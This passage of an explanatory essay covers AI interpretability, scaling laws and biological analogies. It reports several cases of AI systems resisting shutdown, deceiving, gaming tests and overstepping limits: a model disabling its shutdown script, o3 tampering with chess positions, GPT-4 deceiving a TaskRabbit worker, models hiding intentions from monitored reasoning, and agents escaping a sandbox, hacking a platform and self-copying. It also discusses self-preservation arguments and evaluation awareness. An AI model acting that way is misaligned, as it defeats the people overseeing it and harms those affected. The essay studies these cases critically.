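
They also note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers, and infer that studying single components reveals little. But a backup mechanism can hide the importance of a missing part, and removing a layer from the sorting networks revealed their method.

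Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Kästner and Crook count representation engineering as a kind of mechanistic interpretability, and the features in an attribution graph are also patterns across many neurons. Amodei's "MRI for AI" can also be read either way. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that an MRI scan shows which regions of a brain are active but cannot trace a thought from neuron to neuron.

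### The practical turn

In March 2025, two months before Hendrycks and Hiscott published, Google DeepMind's team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It explained why more fully in December. The team had spent much of 2024 improving the autoencoders' scores for reconstructing a model's activity, and in hindsight did not know what those scores meant. A perfect score would have been wonderful, but the team could not say how useful a slightly better one was.

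Nanda's team learned more once it set "proxy tasks", tests researchers can run now in place of a goal they cannot yet test. For example, the team had predicted that a classifier built from an autoencoder's features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Nanda says the autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. If researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, simpler methods do better.

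Another of the team's cases needed no access to the model's internals. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before finishing them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, and the model then always complied.

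Hendrycks thanked Nanda in a comment on the December post, adding that "most people pivot quietly" and that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. The team took a milder position than Hendrycks, writing that ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks should continue, but with a smaller share of the effort. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, said more bluntly that the most ambitious vision of the field "is probably dead".

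Leo Gao of OpenAI disagreed the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which gives his personal views. He compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing messages, which yields a few clues at a time, whereas a debugger lets the programmer see at once that several assumptions were wrong. He also thinks that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail, which matters if future systems differ greatly from present ones.

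Gao's evidence is that circuits are getting simpler. In 2022 researchers explained how a small model picks the right name to finish a sentence, and their explanation needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. OpenAI's newer circuits explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI trained new models to be easy to interpret. Biologists have similarly bred zebrafish that stay transparent as adults. The fish are useful because their organs are otherwise ordinary, but no one has yet shown that OpenAI's models are otherwise like ordinary models.

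He also admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures devised so far. AlgZoo, a collection that appeared in January 2026, consists of networks that nobody had yet explained, even though each has fewer than 1,500 weights.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that once people take the practical approach and judge work on a model's internals against methods that ignore them, the work that survives is whatever beat the benchmark, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model. A commenter on the DeepMind post asked readers to imagine Darwin trying to predict, before he had a theory of evolution, how it would change the world. The DeepMind team answers that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but that too many already do. The team also allows proxy tasks that test understanding directly, such as discovering a goal that someone else has secretly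 trained into a model.

Interpretability research became more practical in 2026. *Actionable Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) surveys ways of using knowledge about a model's internals to steer and improve it, and by December Anthropic's team had also moved towards work with early benefits for safety. Unlike DeepMind's group, Lindsey's had tended to follow their curiosity first and set a practical task at the end, to check what they thought they had found.

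### Behaviour first

Holtzman and colleagues would begin by finding out what models do, since researchers cannot explain a behaviour that nobody has described. They define a behaviour as a rule that predicts some aspect of a model's output from its input. If $X$ is the set of possible inputs and $F$ the aspect of interest, a behaviour is a function

$$B: X \to F$$

For example, $B$ might predict from a prompt whether a language model will get stuck repeating itself, or whether an image generator's picture will contain a dog.

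A good rule is short and predicts a lot. Holtzman and colleagues express this as a quantity to minimise:

$$|C(B)| + \alpha \, H(M \mid B)$$

Here $|C(B)|$ is the length of the rule in bits, $H(M \mid B)$ is the average number of bits still needed to specify the output of the model $M$ after hearing the rule's prediction, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to this second term. Suppose a model gets stuck repeating itself on half of all prompts, and a rule predicts whether this will happen correctly nine times in ten. The rule reduces the uncertainty about whether an output will repeat from 1 bit to about 0.47. If the rule takes 200 bits to write down, it will have saved that many bits after about 380 outputs. A copy of the model would predict every output perfectly if the model used no randomness, but it would be an enormously long rule and explain nothing.

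Test scores cannot replace such rules, because a score does not show how a model achieved it. People discovered by reading GPT-2's output that it would summarise an article if they added "TL;DR" at the end, and only then could they measure how well it did so. Holtzman and colleagues' main example is copying. Researchers noticed in 2019 that transformers could reuse a name from earlier in a text. That led others to look for the attention heads responsible, and then to the discovery of induction heads.

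A catalogue of behaviours would also make it easier to invent tests. If someone noticed that a new model could hide messages in its writing, they could check for them in every task already in the catalogue, such as writing poems, coding or translating.

But a rule may hold only for the kind of input on which researchers checked it. The sorting networks behaved identically on ordinary lists but differently on longer ones. Sonnet 4.5 is a harder case because the test itself made the model behave well. Holtzman and colleagues warned that an input may contain "tells", the poker term for involuntary signs. Sonnet 4.5 evidently responded to some, and researchers needed access to its internal state to correct for them.

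### Lessons from a chimpanzee

Describing behaviour is also harder than it sounds. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares attempts to teach language to apes with research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend.

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". People took this for an invented compound, though she may just have named the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results with a chimpanzee he called Nim Chimpsky. But when he recorded the sessions and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs asking for an orange over and over. Funding for the research soon collapsed.

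Summerfield and colleagues find the same weaknesses in studies of scheming: striking anecdotes, missing controls, no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and language that assumes intentions. In a well-known story, GPT-4 pretended to be blind to persuade a worker on the TaskRabbit website to solve a puzzle for it. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In a chess study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept this as good evidence of cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which might just be poor play.

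The best suggestion is to repeat a test with the same structure but a different story. If a model wavers between finishing its work and obeying an order to shut down, researchers should check whether it also wavers when they tell it to recommend one dessert and then mention that another is better. If so, it may simply handle conflicting instructions badly. DeepMind's shutdown experiment followed similar logic and found a mundane explanation.

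Behaviour with a mundane explanation can still be harmful, as when a model disables its off switch out of confusion. The explanation matters because developers can use it to work out what to fix.

Summerfield and colleagues also object to the term "evaluation awareness". In the study they criticise, models could tell whether a transcript came from a test. They say this doesn't show that a model knows its own situation, just as a computer's ability to sort indoor from outdoor photographs doesn't show that it knows whether it is indoors. The later result with Sonnet 4.5 goes further, because suppressing the pattern for "test" changed the model's own behaviour. It still doesn't show that the model has any experience of being tested. Summerfield and colleagues' wider criticism applies to studies published by mid-2025, and they say that scheming may be a real danger.

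### Controlling something that adapts

In 2023, Jacob Steinhardt described networks as complex adaptive systems, whose parts respond to their surroundings and to one another, and argued that the usual engineering tools are not enough to control them.

An intervention in a complex system can fail because of feedback. A city builds a road to relieve congestion, but the road attracts more drivers and traffic gets worse. Redundancy can also defeat an intervention, though engineers usually welcome it because a spare part can take over from a broken one. If the city closes a street, the cars move to the next one. Backup mechanisms in a network can have the same effect.

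Steinhardt's third concern is emergent goals, which belong to a system as a whole and not to its parts. An ant colony defends itself, for example, though no ant plans the defence. During parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, people relaxed when cases fell and took more care when they rose, so each infected person went on infecting about one other, as if society were aiming for that number. The word "goal" can apply loosely in such cases, since a balance between two tendencies produces the same effect. To tell a goal from a balance, researchers could block a system's usual route to a result and see whether it finds another.

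One of Steinhardt's proposals comes from medicine. A low dose of antibiotic kills the weaker bacteria and lets resistant ones multiply, so doctors give enough to kill them all. Steinhardt thinks it would similarly be a mistake to train a model under careless supervisors and improve the supervision gradually, because the model could learn to fool the first supervisors and then get better at it as supervision improved. If supervision were good from the beginning, the model would have to learn successful deception in one large jump. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment that fits this argument, in which developers monitored models' written reasoning to prevent cheating and the models apparently learned to leave their intentions out of it. But good supervision may not be available at the beginning, particularly for tasks that people cannot judge well.

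Steinhardt also recommends using a variety of models, so that one can stop another that has acquired a harmful goal. This helps only if the models do not share the same fault, and models trained on much the same internet text may well share it. He also warned that a group of systems with different goals could behave worse together than any of them would alone.

An obvious objection is that artificial neurons, unlike drivers, bacteria and companies, don't adapt on their own. Steinhardt gave two replies. The first is that groups of neurons might form something like an agent inside the network. He compared this to obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which patients find reasons to keep giving in to a compulsion, as if the compulsion were protecting itself. This is speculative even as a description of the disorder, and it is weak evidence about networks. His second reply is better. A model in use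 belongs to a larger system that includes people, who do adapt. When developers block one way of getting forbidden answers, users look for another.

A reader objected that the argument is partly circular, because people tend to call a system complex when they find it hard to understand. The reader also argued that governments and central banks get many chances to correct their mistakes. This second objection is fair for traffic, where a city can try again next year, but it is less reassuring about a mistake that nobody could undo.

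### Several levels at once

Kästner and Crook wrote before the dispute over top-down methods, and their proposal makes that dispute look less necessary. They observe that life scientists combine levels. These scientists divide an ability into smaller tasks, look for the parts that perform them, intervene to test whether the parts and tasks match, and sometimes rebuild the mechanism, revising their account as they go. Any single method can detect only certain things. A recording of the brain's electrical activity, for instance, cannot show its anatomy.

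They illustrate the benefit with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify it as a phone. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the error and gives reason to expect it with other labels. Someone could have found the error without looking inside the model, but only if they had thought to test a labeled object.

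Critics might object that neuroscientists have coordinated their work in this way for decades and still cannot explain the brain. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers have far better access to a network than to a brain, and can design networks that are easier to study. They admit that the work is slow and expensive, but they see an advantage in the delay. If governments required some understanding of a system before its use in risky settings, the wait would give policymakers time to catch up. But their main case covers only the early layers of one image network, which is far from the understanding of whole systems they hope for.

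A contest between methods could help researchers decide how to divide their effort. In an experiment that Google DeepMind's team cite, Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a model and asked other researchers to find it. Organisers could give the same model to several teams with equal time and computing power. One team would trace circuits, one would work with whole patterns of activity and one would study only the outputs. Each team would then predict what the model would do in situations unlike any they had tested. If the circuit tracers predicted failures that the others missed, the extra expense of their method would be justified. If steering or careful questioning did as well, Hendrycks and Hiscott would be right about where most of the money should go.

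The organisers would need to repeat the contest with natural faults as well as planted ones. They would also need to use a new kind of architecture, because Gao's argument depends on understanding that will still apply to later models. To test Steinhardt's advice, developers could train copies of one model, some under supervision that starts weak and improves and others under good supervision throughout, and then compare how often each group deceives a supervisor that neither was trained under.

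## Can theory predict learned systems without dissecting them?

The teams in such a contest would all start from a finished model. Physicists can often predict how a system behaves without examining its parts. In the seventeenth century, Robert Boyle worked out how the pressure of a gas depends on its volume without tracking its molecules. Some researchers hope to find similar laws for neural networks that relate a few large-scale quantities without describing the circuits.

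*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* proposes the name "learning mechanics" for such a theory. During training, the slopes of the error push a network through the space of possible weights until it settles where the error is low, much as forces in ordinary mechanics can push an object through space until it rests at the bottom of a valley. The paper compares mechanistic interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics, and predicts that the two will help each other.

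It also attributes the difficulty to the complexity of training rather than to opacity, but it uses "opacity" to mean hidden information, not the lack of an explanation.

### What a scaling law predicts

The best-known laws of this kind are scaling laws. A scaling law is an equation, fitted to measurements, that predicts a model's average error from its size, data and computing power. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and arrived at

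$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the error that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text, since nobody can always guess the next word. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the text does.

DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens of training text. The formula gives 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or 1.993, for Gopher. A model with a quarter of the weights and 1.4 trillion tokens takes roughly as much computing to train, because the computing required grows with the product of weights and tokens. The formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or 1.936, for this smaller model. DeepMind trained it, named it Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Other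 researchers re-examined the fit in 2024 and got noticeably different constants, so the form of the law is better established than the values of its constants.

The formula also implies diminishing returns. Training on ten times as much text multiplies the last term by about 0.52. For Chinchilla, that would lower the loss by 0.078, and another tenfold increase would lower it by only 0.041.

The law doesn't describe circuits or abilities. $L$ is an average over every token, so two models can have the same loss even if one is better at French and the other at code. This averaging is partly why researchers could argue over sudden abilities, since test scores sometimes jumped while the average loss fell smoothly.

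### The losses of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's best models, which AI companies seldom do. This gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes training a predictor on a huge body of text as a "much simpler and less interpretable process" than the many techniques that engineers build around it. He thinks progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI, and he wants developers to agree on limits based partly on models' losses.

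The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss $L$, averaged over all the tokens in a text. Since the loss is a negative logarithm, $e^{-L}$ is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model gives to the right token. The losses below come from a news digest, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
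|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Future models from which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Nobody could have predicted the mathematics from the step from 40% to 47%. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) quotes Pachocki as writing of the abilities in the last row, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

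The losses also began to fall faster, which one would not expect from a simple reading of the scaling laws. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the losses of 13 OpenAI models by date. OpenAI had measured them all on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Because scaling has diminishing returns, one would expect the decline to slow unless the amount of computing grew much faster than before.

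This counts against the theory only if the theory made predictions about dates. A scaling law describes what happens when engineers keep the same recipe and increase the size and the data. Boyle's law similarly holds at a constant temperature, so heating the gas doesn't refute it. OpenAI's graph has dates on the horizontal axis. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says he would still love to see the same plot with training compute on that axis.

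There is decent evidence that the recipe changed. Don't Worry About the Vase reads the graph as showing that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that the steep fall began with GPT-5.3. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Around March 2026, according to the post, it solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research, along with computing power it had not been able to use before. The post presents this as the default hypothesis, not as established fact. If it is right, the slow years were as unusual as the fast months, and the factor of seven compares a period of stalled progress with the recovery from it.

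A training recipe can matter a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one publicly known model design and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. Moving from the oldest text to the newest improved the models as much as using 12.0 times as much computing, and moving from the oldest design to the newest was equivalent to 3.7 times as much. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests because loss on one fixed text would not fairly compare models trained on different texts. They also warn that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have spare capacity.

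Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, also points out that some improvements help large models a lot but small models only a little. A curve fitted to small models may then have the wrong slope for large ones, even if nothing else has changed.

The measurements might be wrong. OpenAI admits that its set of unseen code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the graph corrects for that. The change could distort the early part of the graph, but it came long before the bend in 2026.

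So the 2026 data are evidence against fitting one curve across several changes of recipe, but they hardly test the law itself. To test it, OpenAI could train models of several sizes with its 2026 recipe and see whether their losses lie on a new curve of the same form as the old one. But anyone who defends the law by attributing every surprise to a new recipe can no longer use it to forecast progress over several years, which is what many people want it for.

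### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, helped write the 2020 paper that made scaling laws famous. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. He calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants.

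His main evidence comes from OpenAI's models, which Anthropic scored on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss between about 0.902 and 0.904, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Similarly, two bars of steel with the same composition can differ greatly in hardness if a smith cools one quickly and the other slowly.

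Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to give a lower bound on its abilities but no upper bound. Loss is therefore least useful to people who worry about what a model might be able to do, since they need the upper bound. Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two disagree less than the headlines suggested.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress is not reflected in loss. Among reasoning models with public weights, scores on the Epoch index at any given loss rose about 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models (plausible range 35% to 75%). Based on these figures, a cap on loss could slow progress by at most about half. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models, particularly if a cap pushed those companies to focus entirely on the later stages.

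Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 1.2 on the same word. If one treats the word as a single token and the other as two, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.6, although they predict the word equally well. Researchers can correct for this by measuring loss per character, provided they test both models on the same text.

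### Where an exponent comes from

The exponents in Hoffmann's formula come from measurement, as Kepler's laws of planetary motion did. A theory should derive them from something more basic, as Newton did with Kepler's laws. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* collects five kinds of evidence that researchers are getting closer to such a theory. One is that engineers can now tune some training settings on a small model and transfer them to a large one. Another is that a few very simple networks have exact solutions.

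Consider a network that multiplies its input by one weight $a$ and then by another, $b$, and has to learn to multiply by some positive number $s$. What matters is the product $u = ab$. If the two weights start out equal and the steps are small, $u$ changes during training according to

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s - u)$$

Pierre-François Verhulst proposed this equation in 1838 for a population that grows until it runs short of food. If the weights start close to zero, $u$ hardly moves for a long time, then rises steeply and levels off at $s$. Someone watching only the error would see a long plateau and then a sudden improvement, although the rule never changed.

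Real language models are far too complicated for this treatment, but *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives one of their scaling exponents, which governs how fast error falls with more training text. A model trained on very little text can learn that "upon" often follows "once", because the pair is so common. A link between two words fifty tokens apart is much fainter, and in a small sample it is indistinguishable from coincidence. With more text, the model can detect fainter links and so use words further back.

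The calculation needs two properties of the text. The first is how much easier the next token becomes to predict when one can see more of the preceding tokens. With $n$ tokens in view, the avoidable part of the error falls in proportion to $n^{-\gamma}$. The second is how quickly the strongest correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, which goes as $n^{-\beta}$. Chance fluctuations in a sample of $P$ tokens shrink as $1/\sqrt{P}$, which is also why a pollster has to question four times as many people to halve the margin of error. A link at distance $n$ stands out from chance once $n^{-\beta}$ is larger than $P^{-1/2}$. The model can therefore look back about $P^{1/(2\beta)}$ tokens, and putting this distance into the first relation gives

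$$L(P) - H_\infty \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

where $H_\infty$ is the error that no amount of text would remove.

Cagnetta and colleagues measured $\gamma$ as 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model that can look back ten times as far should therefore have about 47% as much avoidable error. If $\beta$ were exactly 1, looking back that far would require a hundred times as much training text.

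They then trained two families of transformers from scratch on different amounts of TinyStories and of Wikipedia articles. The error fell at close to the predicted rate, especially when the models could process long stretches of text at once. As a stricter check, they compared separate learning curves for predictions from short and long contexts. These curves looked very different but nearly coincided after rescaling with the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

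Cagnetta and colleagues predicted the learning curves without adjusting any number to fit them. But they estimated $\gamma$ from trained models, because there are too many possible contexts to measure it from the text alone, so the theory partly predicts one measurement on trained models from another. They got consistent values of $\gamma$ from three different designs, which suggests that it is a property of the text. The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever lies within its reach, and they expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks.

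The result is still impressive, and it involved no dissection. Similarly, a zoologist could use the physics of water to explain why sharks and dolphins have similar shapes without opening either animal, but would not learn how a shark's gills work.

### Proofs

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* says that the emerging theory favours accurate predictions of the average case over rigorous bounds on the worst case. Average-case predictions are of limited use to someone worried about a rare disaster. Older learning theory provided guarantees, but for much simpler systems, and deep networks perform better than those guarantees can explain.

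Some researchers therefore want to build AI systems that come with a proof of safety. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out the general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The scheme has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system's outputs affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that, under the model, the system meets the specification.

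This works on a small scale. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford examined networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision, each with 300 units that can be on or off. That allows $2^{300}$ combinations, which is far too many to try. Their program could rule out most of them by logic. It proved, for instance, that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, one of the networks always advises a strong right turn.

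Proofs about a network become much harder as it grows, but engineers can sometimes check its outputs instead. For example, people can safely use a network that sorts numbers without understanding how it works, because a few lines of ordinary code can reject any output that is out of order or doesn't contain the same numbers as the input.

The main obstacle is the model of the world. The collision property is easy to write down because it involves only distances, angles and speeds. Proving that an AI system will never design a dangerous virus would require a model that predicts what a new stretch of DNA does in a human body, and biologists cannot yet assign a function to every gene in JCVI-syn3.0. If the model is wrong, the system may be unsafe even if the proof is flawless. The scheme therefore suits narrow tasks with clear rules, such as controlling a machine or writing a program to an exact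 specification, much better than a general assistant.

### Flies and cells

The division of labour between physics and biology makes biology sound more descriptive than it is. Population genetics has had exact mathematical theories for about a century. One concerns drift, the change in how common a version of a gene is that results purely from chance, because some animals happen to leave more offspring than others. Let $H$ be the probability that two copies of a gene, picked at random from a population of $N$ animals, are different versions. After $t$ generations its expected value is

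$$H_t = H_0 \left(1 - \frac{1}{2N}\right)^t$$

In 1956 Peter Buri published a test with 107 small populations of fruit flies. Each began with two equally common versions of an eye-colour gene, and in every generation he picked eight males and eight females at random as parents. After 19 generations, 58 populations had only one version left, and these were split almost evenly between the two, as the theory predicts when neither version gives an advantage.

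For 16 parents, the formula predicts that 55% of the original variety should remain. Buri's flies lost variety faster, at about the rate the formula gives for nine parents, which would leave 34%. Geneticists explain the gap by saying that some of the 16 left few or no offspring, so the "effective" population was smaller. This explanation is reasonable, but it means they fitted $N$ to the data, much as people fit the constants in a scaling law. The theory predicts how fast variety disappears across many bottles but not which version will survive in a particular one, and scaling laws have a similar limit.

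Theories of this kind have done less well inside the cell. Kimmel (2026), in *The new era of predictive biology*, writes that few differential equations can predict complex behaviour such as development, immunity or the response to a drug. He proposes that biologists train AI models on past experiments to predict the results of future ones, instead of first trying to catalogue every part and connection. He holds that being able to predict what a system will do next is already a way of understanding it.

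Kimmel's example is an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that increases the activity of a gene. There are about $10^{60}$ possible sequences of 100 letters, so nobody can test them all. Biologists usually start from a strong enhancer they already know and try small changes to it, so they won't find a much better one with a completely different sequence. Kimmel would measure a few thousand random sequences, train a model on the results, and use it to search the whole range of possible sequences. He says researchers have already designed new proteins this way.

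Kimmel reverses the usual comparison. Researchers borrow methods from biology because networks are opaque, while Kimmel would have biologists rely on an opaque network because cells are too complicated to work out part by part. Giving up a detailed explanation may be worthwhile when the goal is to find a strong enhancer. The argument is weaker when the goal is understanding, because a copy of a cell, like a copy of a model, would predict perfectly without explaining anything. Kimmel also says that predictive biologists care more about how much one measurement reveals about another than about causes. A model built on such associations may fail on interventions that past experiments did not cover. A search for the strongest possible enhancer is likely to end at a sequence unlike anything in the training data, so a biologist would still have to make that sequence and test it in a cell.

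## What does the comparison hide?

The cell in which a biologist tests an enhancer takes in food, repairs its own parts and divides when conditions are good. A trained network does none of these things. Its weights are a file, technicians keep the computers running, and it computes only when somebody sends it an input. People who try to create life in software still treat self-maintenance as an unsolved problem. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, a 2025 overview, lists it among the field's requirements and calls many existing mechanisms for it "symbolic and fragile".

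People can easily take the comparison with organisms too far, and expect a network to resist being switched off or conclude that nobody is to blame for what it does.

### Survival

Every ancestor of every living cell reproduced before it died. Traits that interfered with reproduction tended to disappear, so organisms are very good at staying alive. Training an AI system has no counterpart to dying before reproducing, and a tendency to resist deletion doesn't affect the outcome of training unless the training tasks happen to reward it.

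In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares the pressures that shape animals and language models. Animals evolved drives for power, status and reproduction, along with fear and anger. A language model first learns to imitate human text and then to collect rewards on set problems. Companies also test versions on real users and keep the ones that bring people back each day. These pressures seem more likely to produce flattery than aggression. Karpathy explains models' uneven abilities in the same way. An animal that fails at an essential task may die, so animals are fairly competent all round. Models don't face that threat, so they can still fail at tasks as simple as counting the r's in "strawberry".

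In a 2023 paper, Dan Hendrycks expected natural selection to act on AI. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some kinds leave more descendants than others, and descendants resemble their parents. AI systems seem to meet all three, since companies build many of them, some succeed, and later systems copy features of the successful ones. Hendrycks expected this competition to produce selfish AI because natural selection usually produces selfish creatures.

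*The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, accepts that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but rejects Hendrycks's conclusion. Dogs meet the conditions too, yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from mating. Blind selection, in which nobody decides who reproduces, usually produces selfishness, but Hendrycks's premises establish only that some kind of selection occurs. So far people have decided which AI systems to develop, copy and withdraw, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by outcompeting its rivals. AI systems also lack clear lines of descent, since developers borrow ideas from competitors and sometimes redesign a system from scratch.

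Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domesticated AI is safe. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. Comparing AI with aviation and nuclear energy, they think ruthless competition between companies need not breed selfish AI. Airlines lose passengers when their planes crash, but flattery is a harder case because users may reward it.

Breeders can also select only for traits they can detect. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, draws much the same line as the philosophers do, between "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where nobody does. But their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that breeding can go wrong too, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. To be 95% confident that a fault occurs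 less than once in a million conversations, for example, a tester needs about three million conversations without it, and the test conversations have to resemble the real ones.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a puppy doesn't realise that a breeder is testing it, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently realised that Anthropic was testing it. A vicious dog can hurt only the people near it, while a company runs the same model for millions of people at once.

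Other arguments for expecting AI to preserve itself don't rely on biology. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so an advanced AI will have a strong tendency to keep itself running unless its builders prevent it. Stuart Russell made the same point in a line that Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." The argument requires a system that plans towards a goal and can take into account that someone might switch it off, but not one whose ancestors fought for survival.

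Boudry, who also wrote the Quillette article, thinks this argument rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence relates to motivation. He argues that animals' goals are lasting drives tied to a sense of self, whereas programs' goals are narrow and depend on context. If nobody asks a language model anything, he writes, it will sit there "impassively until the end of time".

That describes an idle model well enough, but people give AI agents long tasks. One of Boudry's readers pointed to agents running on OpenAI models that broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents moved their control software between public services over a weekend. The reader called this "functional self-preservation", but the incident doesn't establish that, because the agents may have avoided detection only as a step in their task. Omohundro's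 argument is about such steps, though, and a narrow goal seems to have been enough to produce them. So the lack of an evolutionary past removes one reason to expect self-preservation, but not the reason Omohundro gives.

AI systems could also acquire an evolutionary past. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which models copied themselves without explicit prompting, or did so by exploiting security holes. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability. Copying alone is not enough for evolution. A computer normally copies a file without errors, so copies of a model would be identical, and selection would have no differences to act on. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses reproduce without mutation. Agents that rewrote their own code or retrained their own weights would supply variation. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of the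 institutes behind *Evolvable AI*, such systems could pass on traits they had acquired and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations.

Domesticated species do escape. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, calls domestication "not always a one-way process". Boudry agrees that AI evolving in the wild would be dangerous, so he and the biologists differ mainly over how close AI is to doing so. He takes some comfort in the rarity with which parasites kill off their host populations, but one fungus has probably driven about ninety species of amphibians extinct since the 1970s.

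### Human text

Comparisons with evolution also leave out where language models get most of their knowledge. *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025) responds to an interview with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton wants machines to learn as animals do, from the consequences of their own actions, and thinks researchers who understood a squirrel would be almost done. He points out that no animal learns the way a language model does in pre-training, with the correct next action supplied at every step.

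Karpathy doubts that animals start from scratch either. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It could not do this if it had to begin with random muscle movements and learn from its mistakes. Evolution has already given its brain a good starting point. Karpathy calls pre-training "our crappy evolution" because it plays a similar role. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they give a network its starting point by training it to imitate a huge number of documents from the internet.

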